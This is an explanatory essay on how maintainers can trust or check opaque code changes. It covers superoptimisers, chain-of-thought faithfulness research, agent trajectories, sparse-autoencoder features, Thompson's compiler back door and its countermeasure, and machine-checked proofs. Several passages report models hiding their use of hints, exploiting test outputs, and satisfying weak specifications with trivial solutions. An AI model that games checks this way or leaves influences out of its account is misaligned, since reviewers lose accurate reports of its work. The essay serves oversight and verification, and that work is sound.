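Thompson's comparison with human design helps explain why such products are rare in ordinary engineering. A person can't calculate every physical interaction on a chip, so designers divide a system into understandable parts and restrict how those parts affect each other. People usually understand what they have designed because they couldn't have designed it without understanding it. An evolutionary search doesn't need to restrict how the parts interact.

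### Instructions that look wrong and are right

A superoptimiser searches for the shortest or fastest sequence of machine instructions that does the same as a given piece of code. Massalin (1987), in *Superoptimizer*, introduced the idea with a program that tries every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until one passes its tests. One of its targets was a function that returns −1 for a negative number, 0 for zero and 1 for a positive number. For one processor, a compiler needed nine instructions and clever programmers six. The superoptimiser found a way to do it in four. On another processor, the Intel 8086, three are enough:

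```
cwd
neg ax
adc dx, dx
```

The number starts in a storage slot called ax, and the answer ends up in one called dx. The code contains no comparisons, although most programmers would expect it to compare the number with zero. It can still be explained briefly. The first instruction sets dx to −1 if the number is negative and to 0 otherwise. The second reverses the number's sign and sets a one-bit value, the carry, to 1 unless the number was zero. The third adds dx to itself and then adds the carry.

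| Number | dx after the first instruction | Carry after the second | dx after the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | −1 | 1 | −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Positive | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |

The three rows cover every possible number, so the table proves that the code is correct. Massalin's program didn't use any such reasoning. It ran candidates on a few chosen numbers and then on all those from −1024 to 1024, and Massalin read the ones that passed to check them. Cox (2008) says the method works "by sheer dumb luck", though he adds that a person can check the results analytically. "Luck" is the wrong word for a search that tries everything in order, but it's true that no single instruction was chosen for a reason.

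Longer sequences are harder to read. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes STOKE, which makes random changes to a program. It always accepts a change that makes the program faster or closer to correct, and sometimes accepts one that makes it worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. The verifier could check fewer than 100 candidates a second, so STOKE used tests to judge candidates during the search and verified only the promising ones.

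STOKE rewrote a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL library as 11 instructions. They ran 1.6 times as fast as the output of the compiler gcc at a high optimisation setting, and slightly faster than code experts had written by hand. The verifier confirmed that the result was equivalent to the original. STOKE's version uses one multiplication, where the compiler's does four and combines the results.

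One of the 11 instructions, `mov edx, edx`, copies a value onto itself, which on this processor also clears the upper half of the 64-bit slot that holds the value. The routine needs that half cleared, so a maintainer who deleted the instruction as useless would break the code. The proof shows that the routine is correct as it stands, but not what each instruction is for, so it is little help to someone who has to change the routine.

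Programmers now use similar methods on code where mistakes would be serious. *PrediPrune* (2025) describes how the superoptimiser Souper combines instructions into candidate replacements and uses a solver to check whether each is equivalent to the original. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) reports proofs for cryptographic routines that the tool SLOTHY had rearranged for speed. In one case, the researchers proved each stage of the optimisation equivalent to the previous one and linked these proofs to an existing proof that the original code was correct. Someone who trusts the proofs and the specification can know that the rearranged code computes the right values without understanding it.

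### A lucky patch and a good hunch

Unlike Thompson's circuit, GenProg's `exit(0)` patch is easy to understand. Anyone who can read the function can see that the program should stop once it has printed the answer. That is a good reason for the patch, although it played no part in the random choice that produced it.

The same can happen with people. Suppose a programmer glances at the delivery function, changes 10 to 20, and can't say what drew their attention to that line. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) points out that human minds are often opaque in Humphreys's sense, to one another and to themselves. We know what went in and what came out, but we have no access to many of the brain processes in between.

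If asked, the programmer could justify the change by pointing to the shop's complaint, though they may have thought of that reason only after making the change. The complaint justifies the patch equally well either way, because whether 20 is the right number depends on what the shop wants. If an opaque making were enough to disqualify a patch, maintainers would have to reject much sound human work.

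A program can also be opaque even though people could have documented every step of its making. Creel describes large climate models that have accumulated kludges, local fixes that make the program run but have no basis in the theory behind it. A programmer may remember why they added each one, for instance because two parts of the model didn't fit together. But after enough of these fixes, there may be no one who understands the program as a whole.

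| Case | Is the making opaque? | Is the product opaque? |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | Yes: the search had no reasons, and a log would leave out the physics | Yes, and partly so even after long analysis |
| Superoptimised code | Yes: no instruction had a reason of its own | At first, but a skilled reader can work it out if it is short |
| GenProg's `exit(0)` | Yes: there is no reason to find | No |
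| The programmer's hunch | Yes, even to the programmer | No |
| A model full of kludges | Not necessarily | Yes |

A language model's one-line change to the delivery function is like the hunch, because the code is easy to follow even though the process that produced it is opaque. A coding agent's large patch can be opaque in both respects, at least to a maintainer with only an afternoon to read it. Whether the code counts as opaque can change as someone studies it.

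## Explanations, records and the inside of the model

Suppose a coding agent has changed `x > 10` to `x > 20` in the shop's delivery function, and the maintainer wants to know why. They can ask the model, read the trajectory of the run or, with access to the weights, examine the model's calculation. An account of the edit is faithful if it matches what produced the edit. A faithful account can still be incomplete, for instance if it explains the new number but omits that the agent never looked for the same mistake in `basket.c`. It can also be useless to a reviewer, for instance if it lists the billions of multiplications that produced the 20.

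### What the model writes about its own work

The easiest way to learn why a model took a step is to ask it, but its answer may not match the calculation it performed. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another determined that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

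The school method also gives 95, so the text didn't show that the actual calculation was different. A maintainer who asks about the 20 has the same problem. The model will probably cite the shop's complaint, and it might do so even if the number came from somewhere else, such as a comment in another file.

An explanation written after the edit can't have influenced it. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and this text can influence the edit because it is in the context when the model writes the patch. To test whether the chain of thought leaves out other influences, researchers add a hint to a question. If the model's answer changes to match the hint, a faithful chain of thought should include the hint.

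In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models with public weights, adding six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or metadata that gives an answer away. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young compares these rates with those from an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, which were 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rates depend on how acknowledgement is judged, and three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

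The omissions most relevant to repair are probably those that hide shortcuts that work. A model might see the expected output in a test, write code that produces it, and present that code as the shop's rule. Young reports that when training taught models to exploit hints for a higher score, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. He also cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. When a hint is helpful, the reader sees no wrong answer that would make them suspect the model used it.

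Reviewers will also miss a lot if they read only the closing summary of an agent's run. In a keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' working but only about 28.6% of their final answers. He suggests that the models suppress the information, though final answers may omit most of the working just because they are shorter.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to measuring faithfulness by counting how often models mention hints. A model can mention a hint that had no influence, and the paper argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning one that did. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments for option C, and those arguments might then determine the answer. The reasoning would be accurate but incomplete. The objection seems right, though the paper's experiments used models with only 3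 to 8 billion weights. But it doesn't much help someone reviewing a patch, who needs to know whether the reasoning began with a test's expected output.

A more direct check is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied substantially between tasks. For the delivery function, someone could change "20 pounds" to "25 pounds" in the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the model still wrote `x > 20`, the sentence containing the weight probably hadn't determined the number in the code. The test requires control over the model's reasoning, which people who use a model over the internet may not have.

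A model's stated reasoning can still help a reviewer. If it includes a plan to return whatever value the test expects, the reviewer has a good reason to reject the patch. The absence of such a plan is only weak evidence in the patch's favor, and it may be getting weaker. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

### Explanations built from experiments

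One way to make an explanation more trustworthy is to build the patch from it. Kang, Yoo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*, did this with a tool called AutoSD, which imitates how careful programmers debug. It gives a language model the faulty function, the failing test and the error message, and takes it through up to three rounds of hypothesis and experiment. For the delivery function, two rounds might look like this:

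| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The condition on line 2 is wrongly true for a 15-pound order | The limit should be 20 |
| Prediction | `x > 10` is true when x is 15 | With 20 in place of 10, the failing test passes |
| Experiment | Stop at line 2 and print `x > 10` | Make the change and run the test |
| Observation | True | The test passes |
| Conclusion | Supported | Supported, and debugging is finished |

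The model writes everything except the observations, which come from a real debugger or test run. AutoSD then removes rejected hypotheses from the context and asks the model for a patch. The reviewer can see all the rounds, including those with rejected hypotheses.

The observations are facts about the program, and anyone can reproduce them. They also affect the patches, at least on average. When Kang and colleagues used observations generated by the model instead of real ones, the share of runs that produced a plausible patch fell from 73% to 63%. With real observations, patches were more likely to pass if the model had marked debugging as finished, but with invented observations they were less likely to pass.

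It is less clear that the hypotheses produced any particular patch. The same model without the procedure correctly repaired 87 bugs in one part of Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, while AutoSD repaired 76. In another part, the model alone repaired 110 and AutoSD repaired 113. Many patches might therefore have been the same without the reasoning that precedes them. The experiments also justify only what they test. For example, the second round above would have gone equally well with a limit of 15.

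Kang and colleagues tested whether the explanations helped people, which is a separate question from faithfulness. They asked 14 students and six professional developers to judge six patches each, with explanations for three of them. Reviewers took about as long with an explanation as without, and they were more accurate on five of the six real bugs. The effect is uncertain because only about five people saw each patch with its explanation and five without, so one person's answer could change the accuracy by 20 percentage points.

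For one wrong patch, none of the model's hypotheses had held up and the explanation had little to do with the code. Reviewers disliked that explanation, but those who saw it judged the patch more accurately, perhaps because the explanation was obviously weak. For an artificial bug, accuracy fell, and those who got it wrong had accepted the model's reasoning without much scrutiny. Only one of the six professionals was satisfied with the tool. Some wanted explanations that referred to the specification or the business rules, because without these they had to verify everything themselves and still learned little.

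### Claims that a reviewer can test

*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked what newer models write about a bug when they repair it. The researchers gave 832 bugs from Defects4J to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without tools. Besides writing a patch, a model had to either pick out the existing tests that exposed the bug, predict which lines those tests would run, or write new tests that exposed it. The researchers could check each of these answers by running the program.

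The models picked exactly the right tests for only 23.0% to 40.9% of bugs. Fewer than half of each model's new tests were valid, meaning that they failed on the faulty program and passed with the developers' fix. The models did better when their patches passed all the developers' tests, but 45.7% to 67.7% of their new tests were still invalid. Sometimes the patch and the test contained the same mistake, so a reviewer who saw only those two would have found that they agreed. Nine of the tests the researchers examined by hand failed on the faulty program and passed with the model's patch, but failed with the developers' fix.

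Cai and colleagues also report "hallucinations" in 72.7% of the 812 repairs they read. They use the word for any patch that doesn't compile, fails a test or departs from the intended fix, so the figure is mostly a count of wrong patches. A more informative finding is that in 45.9% of these, the model had changed code that didn't cause the bug. About 16% of the wrong patches passed every test.

One comparison in the study bears directly on faithfulness. The models tried to repair 404 bugs both with and without a test in the prompt that exposed the bug. With the test, GPT-5 produced a passing patch for 172 bugs. It also produced one without the test for 113 of these, or about two thirds, though it may have had more attempts without the test, which would make the overlap larger. As with the error messages given to small models, a fix produced with the test does not necessarily depend on it.

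Cai and colleagues recommend treating such output as "verifiable behavioral claims rather than inherently reliable explanations". For example, if a model writes that the 15-pound test fails because line 3 runs, a reviewer can check this in seconds. A false statement is a reason to examine the patch more closely. If the statement is true, the model has described this part of the bug correctly, but that description may have had no effect on the patch.

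### What the trajectory records

The harness records the commands and results in a trajectory, so they accurately show what the agent did unless the agent can tamper with the log. The model writes the messages between them, which have the same weaknesses as any stated reasoning.

*Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) studied such records for five repair agents, including Agentless and SWE-agent, on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, both now old models. The trajectories were so long that the researchers had another language model summarise each step. People then corrected the summaries and checked the results against the agents' source code and documentation. So even with a complete record, somebody has to decide which steps count as the same kind of action and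 which ones matter.

The records show how thoroughly an agent checked its work, which a diff can't. Agentless wrote a test to reproduce the bug in 98–99% of cases and SWE-agent in 82–93%, but these tests triggered the bug only 41–57% of the time. Between 17% and 26% of SWE-agent's patches passed the agent's own test and then failed the benchmark's tests, compared with 4–5% of Agentless's patches. Ceka and colleagues attribute the difference to Agentless's fixed steps for testing.

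The agents also differed in how often they ran existing tests relevant to the issue, meaning those the benchmark uses to check that nothing else broke. AutoCodeRover ran some of these in every case because it runs all the tests by default. Agentless ran some in 45% of cases. An agent called MASAI did so in only 4%, although it ran at least one existing test for more than 85% of tasks. A report that the tests passed could therefore mean that an agent had run relevant tests or only other ones.

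Reviewers have to interpret even recorded results with care. Ceka and colleagues detected successful reproductions in Agentless by looking for messages such as "Issue reproduced" in the output. The harness records such a message accurately, but the message is only as reliable as the condition that the test checks before printing it. Xu and Wu reran agents' checks on the original code and found that many of the passing checks also passed with the bug still there.

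How much there is to review depends heavily on the agent. The table gives averages for 424 issues, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model in all four agents:

| Author of the patch | Lines in the diff | Files edited | Files added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 38.7 | 1.26 | 0 |
| Agentless | 22.0 | 1.01 | 0 |
| AutoCodeRover | 23.0 | 1.03 | 0 |
| SWE-agent | 101.5 | 2.96 | 1.60 |
| OpenHands | 474.2 | 5.18 | 3.97 |

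Some very large patches probably raise the average for OpenHands, since its diffs were longer on the easiest issues (857 lines) than on hard ones (260). Still, a reviewer of a SWE-agent or OpenHands patch often has to work out why a file is there. Few of the files OpenHands added were tests to reproduce the bug. The trajectory can help by showing when the agent created a file and whether it ever ran it.

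A trajectory is most useful for checking the agent's own summary. If the agent writes "I checked for other uses of this limit", the trajectory shows whether it ran such a search. The trajectory doesn't explain why the agent made its choices, and knowing how one agent usually works is little help in interpreting another. Ceka and colleagues found no step that all five agents followed with the same next step.

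### Features inside the model

The third option is to look at the model's calculations. As a model processes a token, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. Individual activations are hard to interpret because the network uses each one for many purposes. A single activation might be high for Python syntax, academic citations and Korean text.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to translate such a list into a more readable one. The new list is several times longer, but nearly all its entries are zero. The autoencoder must be able to rebuild the original from the few entries that aren't, so training tries to minimise

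(error in the rebuilt list)² + λ × (number of non-zero entries)

where λ sets the penalty for each extra entry. Each position in the long list is called a feature. It has a fixed direction, which is the pattern it contributes to the activations when its value isn't zero. The hope is that each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing. Researchers still have to work out what that is, for example by looking at the text that activates it.

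Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features related to whether code is correct. They used Gemma-2-2b, a small model with 26 layers, and 1,000 short Python problems. Each prompt contained a description and three tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all three. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. They picked the feature whose values differed most between problems the model later got right and those it got wrong, relative to how much the values varied.

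The feature is therefore a forecast based on the prompt, since there is no program yet for it to respond to. Its recall was 0.985, meaning that it flagged 98.5% of the programs that turned out wrong. Its precision was 0.703, meaning that 70.3% of the programs it flagged were wrong. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The result was 0.821, and Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the feature predicts errors reliably enough to serve as an alarm for developers.

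But the model solved only 29.9% of the problems. Out of 1,000 programs, about 701 would be wrong and 299 right. With the reported precision and recall, the feature would flag about 690 of the wrong programs and 292 of the right ones. Only about 18 programs would get no flag, and more than half of those would be wrong. An alarm that flagged every program would have a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.824, slightly higher than the feature's.

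The same comparison is possible for the study's other F1 scores. One is for a feature meant to predict correct code, and one is for the error feature in a version of Gemma that was trained further to follow instructions and solved 38.4% of the problems.

| What the feature should predict | F1 of the feature | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong code | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Correct code | 0.504 | 0.460 |
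| Wrong code, instruction-trained model | 0.772 | 0.762 |

The gap between 0.821 and 0.504 arises because wrong programs are much more common than correct ones. Tahimic and Cheng infer from it that the model represents errors but has no matching representation of correctness. The table doesn't support this, because the feature for correct code improves more on blind flagging than the feature for errors does.

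The AUROC is a fairer measure here because it doesn't depend on how many programs are wrong. It is the probability that a feature has a higher value for a randomly chosen wrong program than for a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Both features scored about 0.6, so they contain a little information about the outcome.

### Changing the calculation

A feature that is active when a model makes errors may not cause them. Tahimic and Cheng tested for a causal role by steering, which here meant adding 29 times a feature's direction to the model's activations while it wrote code. They used a different feature, which was active more often before correct programs than before wrong ones. Steering fixed 4.04% of the programs that had been wrong and broke 14.66% of those that had been right. Out of 1,000 programs, it would fix about 28 and break about 44.

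The researchers suggest steering only when the error feature predicts a mistake. With the feature they found, this would make almost no difference, because it also flags about 98% of the correct programs. Selective steering would need a feature that distinguishes incorrect programs from correct ones much better.

They also removed the steering direction from the model. This broke 83.6% of the programs that had been correct, compared with 19.0% when they removed an unrelated direction. The model often wrote only comments or nothing. The direction therefore plays a causal part in writing code, but the result doesn't show that it represents correctness, because losing the ability to write code would also break correct programs. Steering mostly raised the probability of spaces, tabs and comment marks, although the logic did improve in some of the corrected programs.

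Steering with this feature also increased the model's attention to the tests (how strongly it draws on that part of the prompt) by 14.6 percentage points and reduced its attention to the description. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that success depends more on the tests than on the description, which goes beyond the evidence because this steering broke more programs than it fixed. A reliable measurement of this kind would still help a maintainer, because it could suggest whether the 20 came from the shop's complaint or from a test.

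### Finished code and larger models

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, applied the method to finished code, which is closer to what a reviewer works with. They ran faulty and repaired versions of Java functions through two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, and selected the features that differed most between the versions. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, then used these features to classify each function as faulty or not.

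Half of the functions were faulty, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.67.

| Source of the bugs | Number of bugs | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recent bugs from GitHub projects | 90 | 0.89 |
| Defects4J | 488 | 0.76 |
| Bugs that people planted in short programs | 162 | 0.67 |

The best result, 0.89, comes from the smallest collection, where the test set was a fifth of the functions, or only about 36. Melo and colleagues also tried every layer and several numbers of features, so this result may be partly luck. For the planted bugs, the method did no better than flagging everything. The result for Defects4J is the most convincing, and suggests that even small models' activations contain some information about bugs.

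This approach can also point to a place in the code. In one example, a function that built a database address added a slash even when no database name followed. A feature in GPT-2 Small had higher values around the code that joined the pieces of the address. That might help a reviewer decide where to look, but it doesn't identify the mistake, and joining text is usually harmless.

GPT-2 Small and the Gemma models are far smaller than the models that write patches in 2026, so these results are weak evidence of what the same methods would find in a current model. Anthropic's work on addition used a larger model and explained a single answer step by step, which is closer to what a maintainer wants. But Anthropic said that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that understanding that fraction took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of a few dozen words.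 An agent's context for one repair can contain thousands of words of code, test output and earlier commands. At that rate, finding out where the 20 came from would take a maintainer much longer than rewriting the delivery function.

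## Checking the result without understanding the process

If explaining an edit takes longer than rewriting the function, a maintainer may do better to check the finished code and ignore how it came about. But a check of the source code only helps if the program that runs matches that source. Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a compiler that breaks this match and leaves no sign of it in the source. (He helped create Unix, and is not the Thompson who evolved the tone-detecting circuit.)

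### A back door outside the source

Programmers write the C compiler in C, so each version of the compiler translates the source of the next. Thompson's harmless example is the code `\v`, which stands for a vertical tab, character number 11. An old compiler doesn't recognise `\v`, so a programmer first writes the number 11 into the compiler's source. Once they compile and install that version, they can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the installed compiler now translates `\v` as 11. The source no longer contains the number, but each later version gets it from the machine code of the version before.

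A back door can spread in the same way:

1. Thompson added code to the compiler's source that recognises the Unix login program and changes it during translation, so that it also accepts a password he knows.
2. He added more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into the result.
3. He compiled this source and installed the result as the official compiler.
4. He deleted both additions from the source.

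Anyone who then read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, but recompiling the compiler from its clean source would reproduce the back door. Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Ken Thompson tried his compiler back door on another group at Bell Labs. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that nobody ever detected it. But according to *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes on Thompson's lecture, somebody noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. Nobody in either account found the back door by reading the source.

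### Comparing with a second compiler

Wheeler's solution uses another compiler, T, to test the suspect compiler, A, whose published source is S. The first step below is a preliminary check that A can reproduce itself, and the last two are the double compilation.

| Step | If A matches its source | If A contains a hidden back door |
|---|---|---|
| Compile S with A | The result is identical to A | The result is identical to A |
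| Compile S with T, which gives B | B behaves as S prescribes | B behaves as S prescribes |
| Compile S with B, which gives C | C is identical to A | C lacks the back door and differs from A |

B's instructions differ from A's because T translates code differently. But B should do the same job, so when it compiles S, it should produce exactly the same file as an uncompromised A would. A person only has to compare the two files bit by bit, without understanding either.

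The method assumes that T treats every construct in S as A does, that the settings are the same, and that the compiler always produces the same output from the same input, without adding the current time, for example. If one of these assumptions fails, C can differ from A even though nobody has tampered with anything. A match is misleading only if T, or the computer it runs on, contains a trigger that reacts to S in the same way as A's. T may have other back doors without affecting the result. Wheeler suggests making a shared trigger unlikely by choosing a T with a separate history, ideally one written before A existed. He demonstrated the method on the Tiny C Compiler, with gcc as T.

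A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source. If somebody wrote a back door into S, both files will contain it, but a reader can find it in the source.

Most people install programs that somebody else compiled, so they have a similar worry about everything they run. According to *Lila* (2026), a build is reproducible if the same source, in a defined environment, gives identical machine code on any computer. Independent verifiers can then rebuild a program and compare the result with the vendor's version. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that users benefit only if somebody does this and warns them of differences, and that very few independent verifiers exist.

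Reproducible builds don't stop Thompson's attack by themselves. If everyone rebuilds with the same subverted compiler, all the files will match, but they will all contain the same back door. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) therefore recommends combining them with bootstrappable builds, in which people build the compiler itself, starting from a very small program they can inspect.

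### Proofs, validators and certificates

Comparing files works only when two tools should produce the same file. Two repair tools, or two runs of one coding agent, will usually write different patches, so somebody has to compare what the code does. There are three main ways to get a guarantee about its behavior.

One way to trust a tool's results without following its steps is to prove the tool correct once. Most stages of CompCert, a C compiler, have a machine-checked proof. Roughly, it shows that whenever the compiler produces machine code, that code behaves in a way the source program allows, so users don't have to examine each compilation. This is possible because a compiler's specification is the same for every input: preserve the program's meaning. A repair tool is harder to prove correct because it has to do what its user wants, which differs each time and is rarely written in formal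 logic.

Translation validation checks the output of each run instead of proving the tool correct. A validator uses a solver to check whether any input would make the original code and its translation behave differently, much as STOKE's verifier did for rewritten code. The validator can fail to prove that a correct translation is correct. When that happens, the safe choice is to keep the slower original code.

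A certifying algorithm produces evidence along with its answer, so that the answer can be checked. For example, finding that 1,022,117 is not prime by dividing it by each prime in order takes 169 divisions, but someone given the factors 1,009 and 1,013 can confirm it with one multiplication. The two factors are a certificate, and it is equally valid whether it came from a careful method, a lucky guess or a language model.

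The greatest common divisor, which GenProg's sample program computes, has a certificate too. For 1071 and 1029, a certifying program would return 21 together with −24 and 25, because

−24 × 1071 + 25 × 1029 = 21

The user first confirms that 21 divides both numbers. Any other number that divides both must also divide the left-hand side of the equation, and therefore 21, so it can't be larger than 21. GenProg's bad variant, which printed 1029, would fail the first check because 1029 doesn't divide 1071. The program can still be wrong on other inputs, but a user who checks the certificate will notice every wrong answer.

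Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, applies this to whole programs. The supplier attaches a proof that the code obeys a rule, such as never reading or writing outside an array. The recipient runs a small proof checker before running the code, so they don't need to trust the supplier or the supplier's compiler. For the string-copying function, the rule could be the constraint that ExtractFix inferred.

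### What random testing found in compilers

CompCert gave researchers a chance to test how useful a proof is in practice. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) described Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result under the rules of C. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so they didn't need a separate oracle to supply the correct output.

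"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports, including 79 for GCC and 202 for LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, a version of GCC distributed with Ubuntu Linux compiled a comparison so that 1 counted as greater than 255.

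CompCert had bugs as well, but in different places:

- Six made it produce wrong code without a warning. In one, it treated −1 as greater than 0 or 1. All six were in the front end, which the proof did not cover. The main developer later extended the proof to include some of this code.
- Two led to an instruction with the number −44,432, which doesn't fit into the 16 bits available for it on the PowerPC processor. The proof covered this stage, but the description of the processor that it relied on did not include the limit. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction.

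There were also a handful of crashes. But Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found none of the optimisation bugs they had found in every other compiler. As of early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors.

Csmith did not generate programs with strings or fractional numbers, among other things, so its tests could have missed bugs involving those features. Ordinary compilers had also improved a lot, partly because their developers fixed the bugs Csmith found. In an experiment with a million programs, the newest LLVM had a wrong-code rate of 0.0002% and the newest GCC 0.0054%. Testing can evidently make a compiler very reliable on the kind of program it is tested with. The proof of CompCert's optimisations also covers kinds of programs that Csmith would not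 generate, provided the descriptions of C and the processor are right.

### Models that write the proof as well

It took experts years to prove CompCert correct, and the effort needed for such proofs has kept them rare. Language models can now write many of them. This function returns the largest number in an array:

```c
int largest(int a[], int n) {    // n is at least 1
    int m = a[0];
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
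        if (a[i] > m) m = a[i];
    return m;
}
```

Suppose the specification requires the result to be at least as large as every element. To prove this for all arrays, the author supplies a loop invariant, a condition that holds before every round of the loop. Here it is that m is at least as large as each of the first i elements. The proof has three steps:

1. At the start, i is 1 and m is the first element, so the invariant holds.
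2. In each round, m either is already at least as large as the next element or takes that element's value, which is larger than the old m. Either way, the invariant holds for one more element.
3. The loop ends when i equals n, and the invariant then covers the whole array.

In Dafny and in Verus, which checks Rust programs, a solver carries out most of these steps and the author mainly supplies invariants and hints. In Lean, the author must supply more of the reasoning. Either way, the checker accepts or rejects the proof regardless of who wrote it, so the model can make as many wrong attempts as its budget allows.

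In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models specifications in the three languages and had them write both the code and the proof. After a rejection, the model was given the error messages and could try again, usually with five attempts in total.

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
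| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

No single model reached the headline figures in the last column. Bursuc and colleagues attribute the lower rate in Verus partly to Rust's fixed-size integers, which can overflow and make the proofs harder. They think the rate in Lean was lower because the models' training in it was mostly on mathematics.

These models are more than a year old, and newer systems do much better on larger tasks. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that its method raised the score on Verina, a set of Lean tasks, from 15% to 55% with a small budget. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 43 multi-module projects adapted from real software. The agents had to write all the code and prove every specification. The best agent completed 27 projects. Every agent failed on the same ten projects, mostly because those projects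 had specifications that concerned several modules at once. The agents tried to prove each specification separately and didn't build up intermediate results to share between proofs.

It is hard to name the largest program that a model has proved correct, because people usually report the length of the proof and not of the program. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists several long ones:

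- A Microsoft team used models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures, with over 100,000 lines of proof. This is the longest on the list, but each program in it is small.
- A 39,000-line proof concerns the rules of a programming language called Move.
- A 7,800-line proof covers one stage of CertiRocq, a compiler.

The CertiRocq proof is probably the most instructive example. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* describes how Paraskevopoulou guided Claude Opus 4.6 but wrote none of the proof code herself. The work took about 96 hours, whereas experts had spent several months on a similar proof for a related compiler stage. The model could use that earlier proof as a template, so the comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage.

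Models can still write much larger programs than they can prove correct. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents built in two weeks for under $20,000. It can compile Linux, but as of February 2026 nobody had proved it correct.

### What the proof leaves out

The specification of the `largest` function has a hole. This version also satisfies it:

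```c
int largest(int a[], int n) { return 2147483647; }
```

That is the largest value an ordinary C integer can hold on most machines, so it is at least as large as every element of every array. The proof is correct, and shorter than the proof for the version that computes the maximum. The specification omits the requirement that the result occur in the array. Adding that requirement rules out the constant, and the invariant for the version that computes the maximum must then also state that m is one of the first i elements.

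Even then, a function could overwrite the whole array with zeros and return 0. If the specification refers to the array as it is when the function returns, both clauses hold. A third clause, that the array must not change, rules this out.

Models do exploit weak specifications. Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. When a Dafny specification was weak, the models gave trivial solutions. The researchers call this correct behaviour, which is fair, since the models' only task was to satisfy the specification.

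A specification can also be missing altogether. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing method in which a model writes a program in Dafny for later translation into Python. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for one set of simple problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the clause that states what must be true of the result. For those programs, the verifier checked properties such as whether the program terminates, but not whether the answer was right. On two other sets of problems, about 90% had no postcondition.

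Much of this is due to the prompt, whose example had no postcondition either, so the experiment doesn't measure how well models write specifications when asked for them. But it shows that "99.1% verified" can mean very little.

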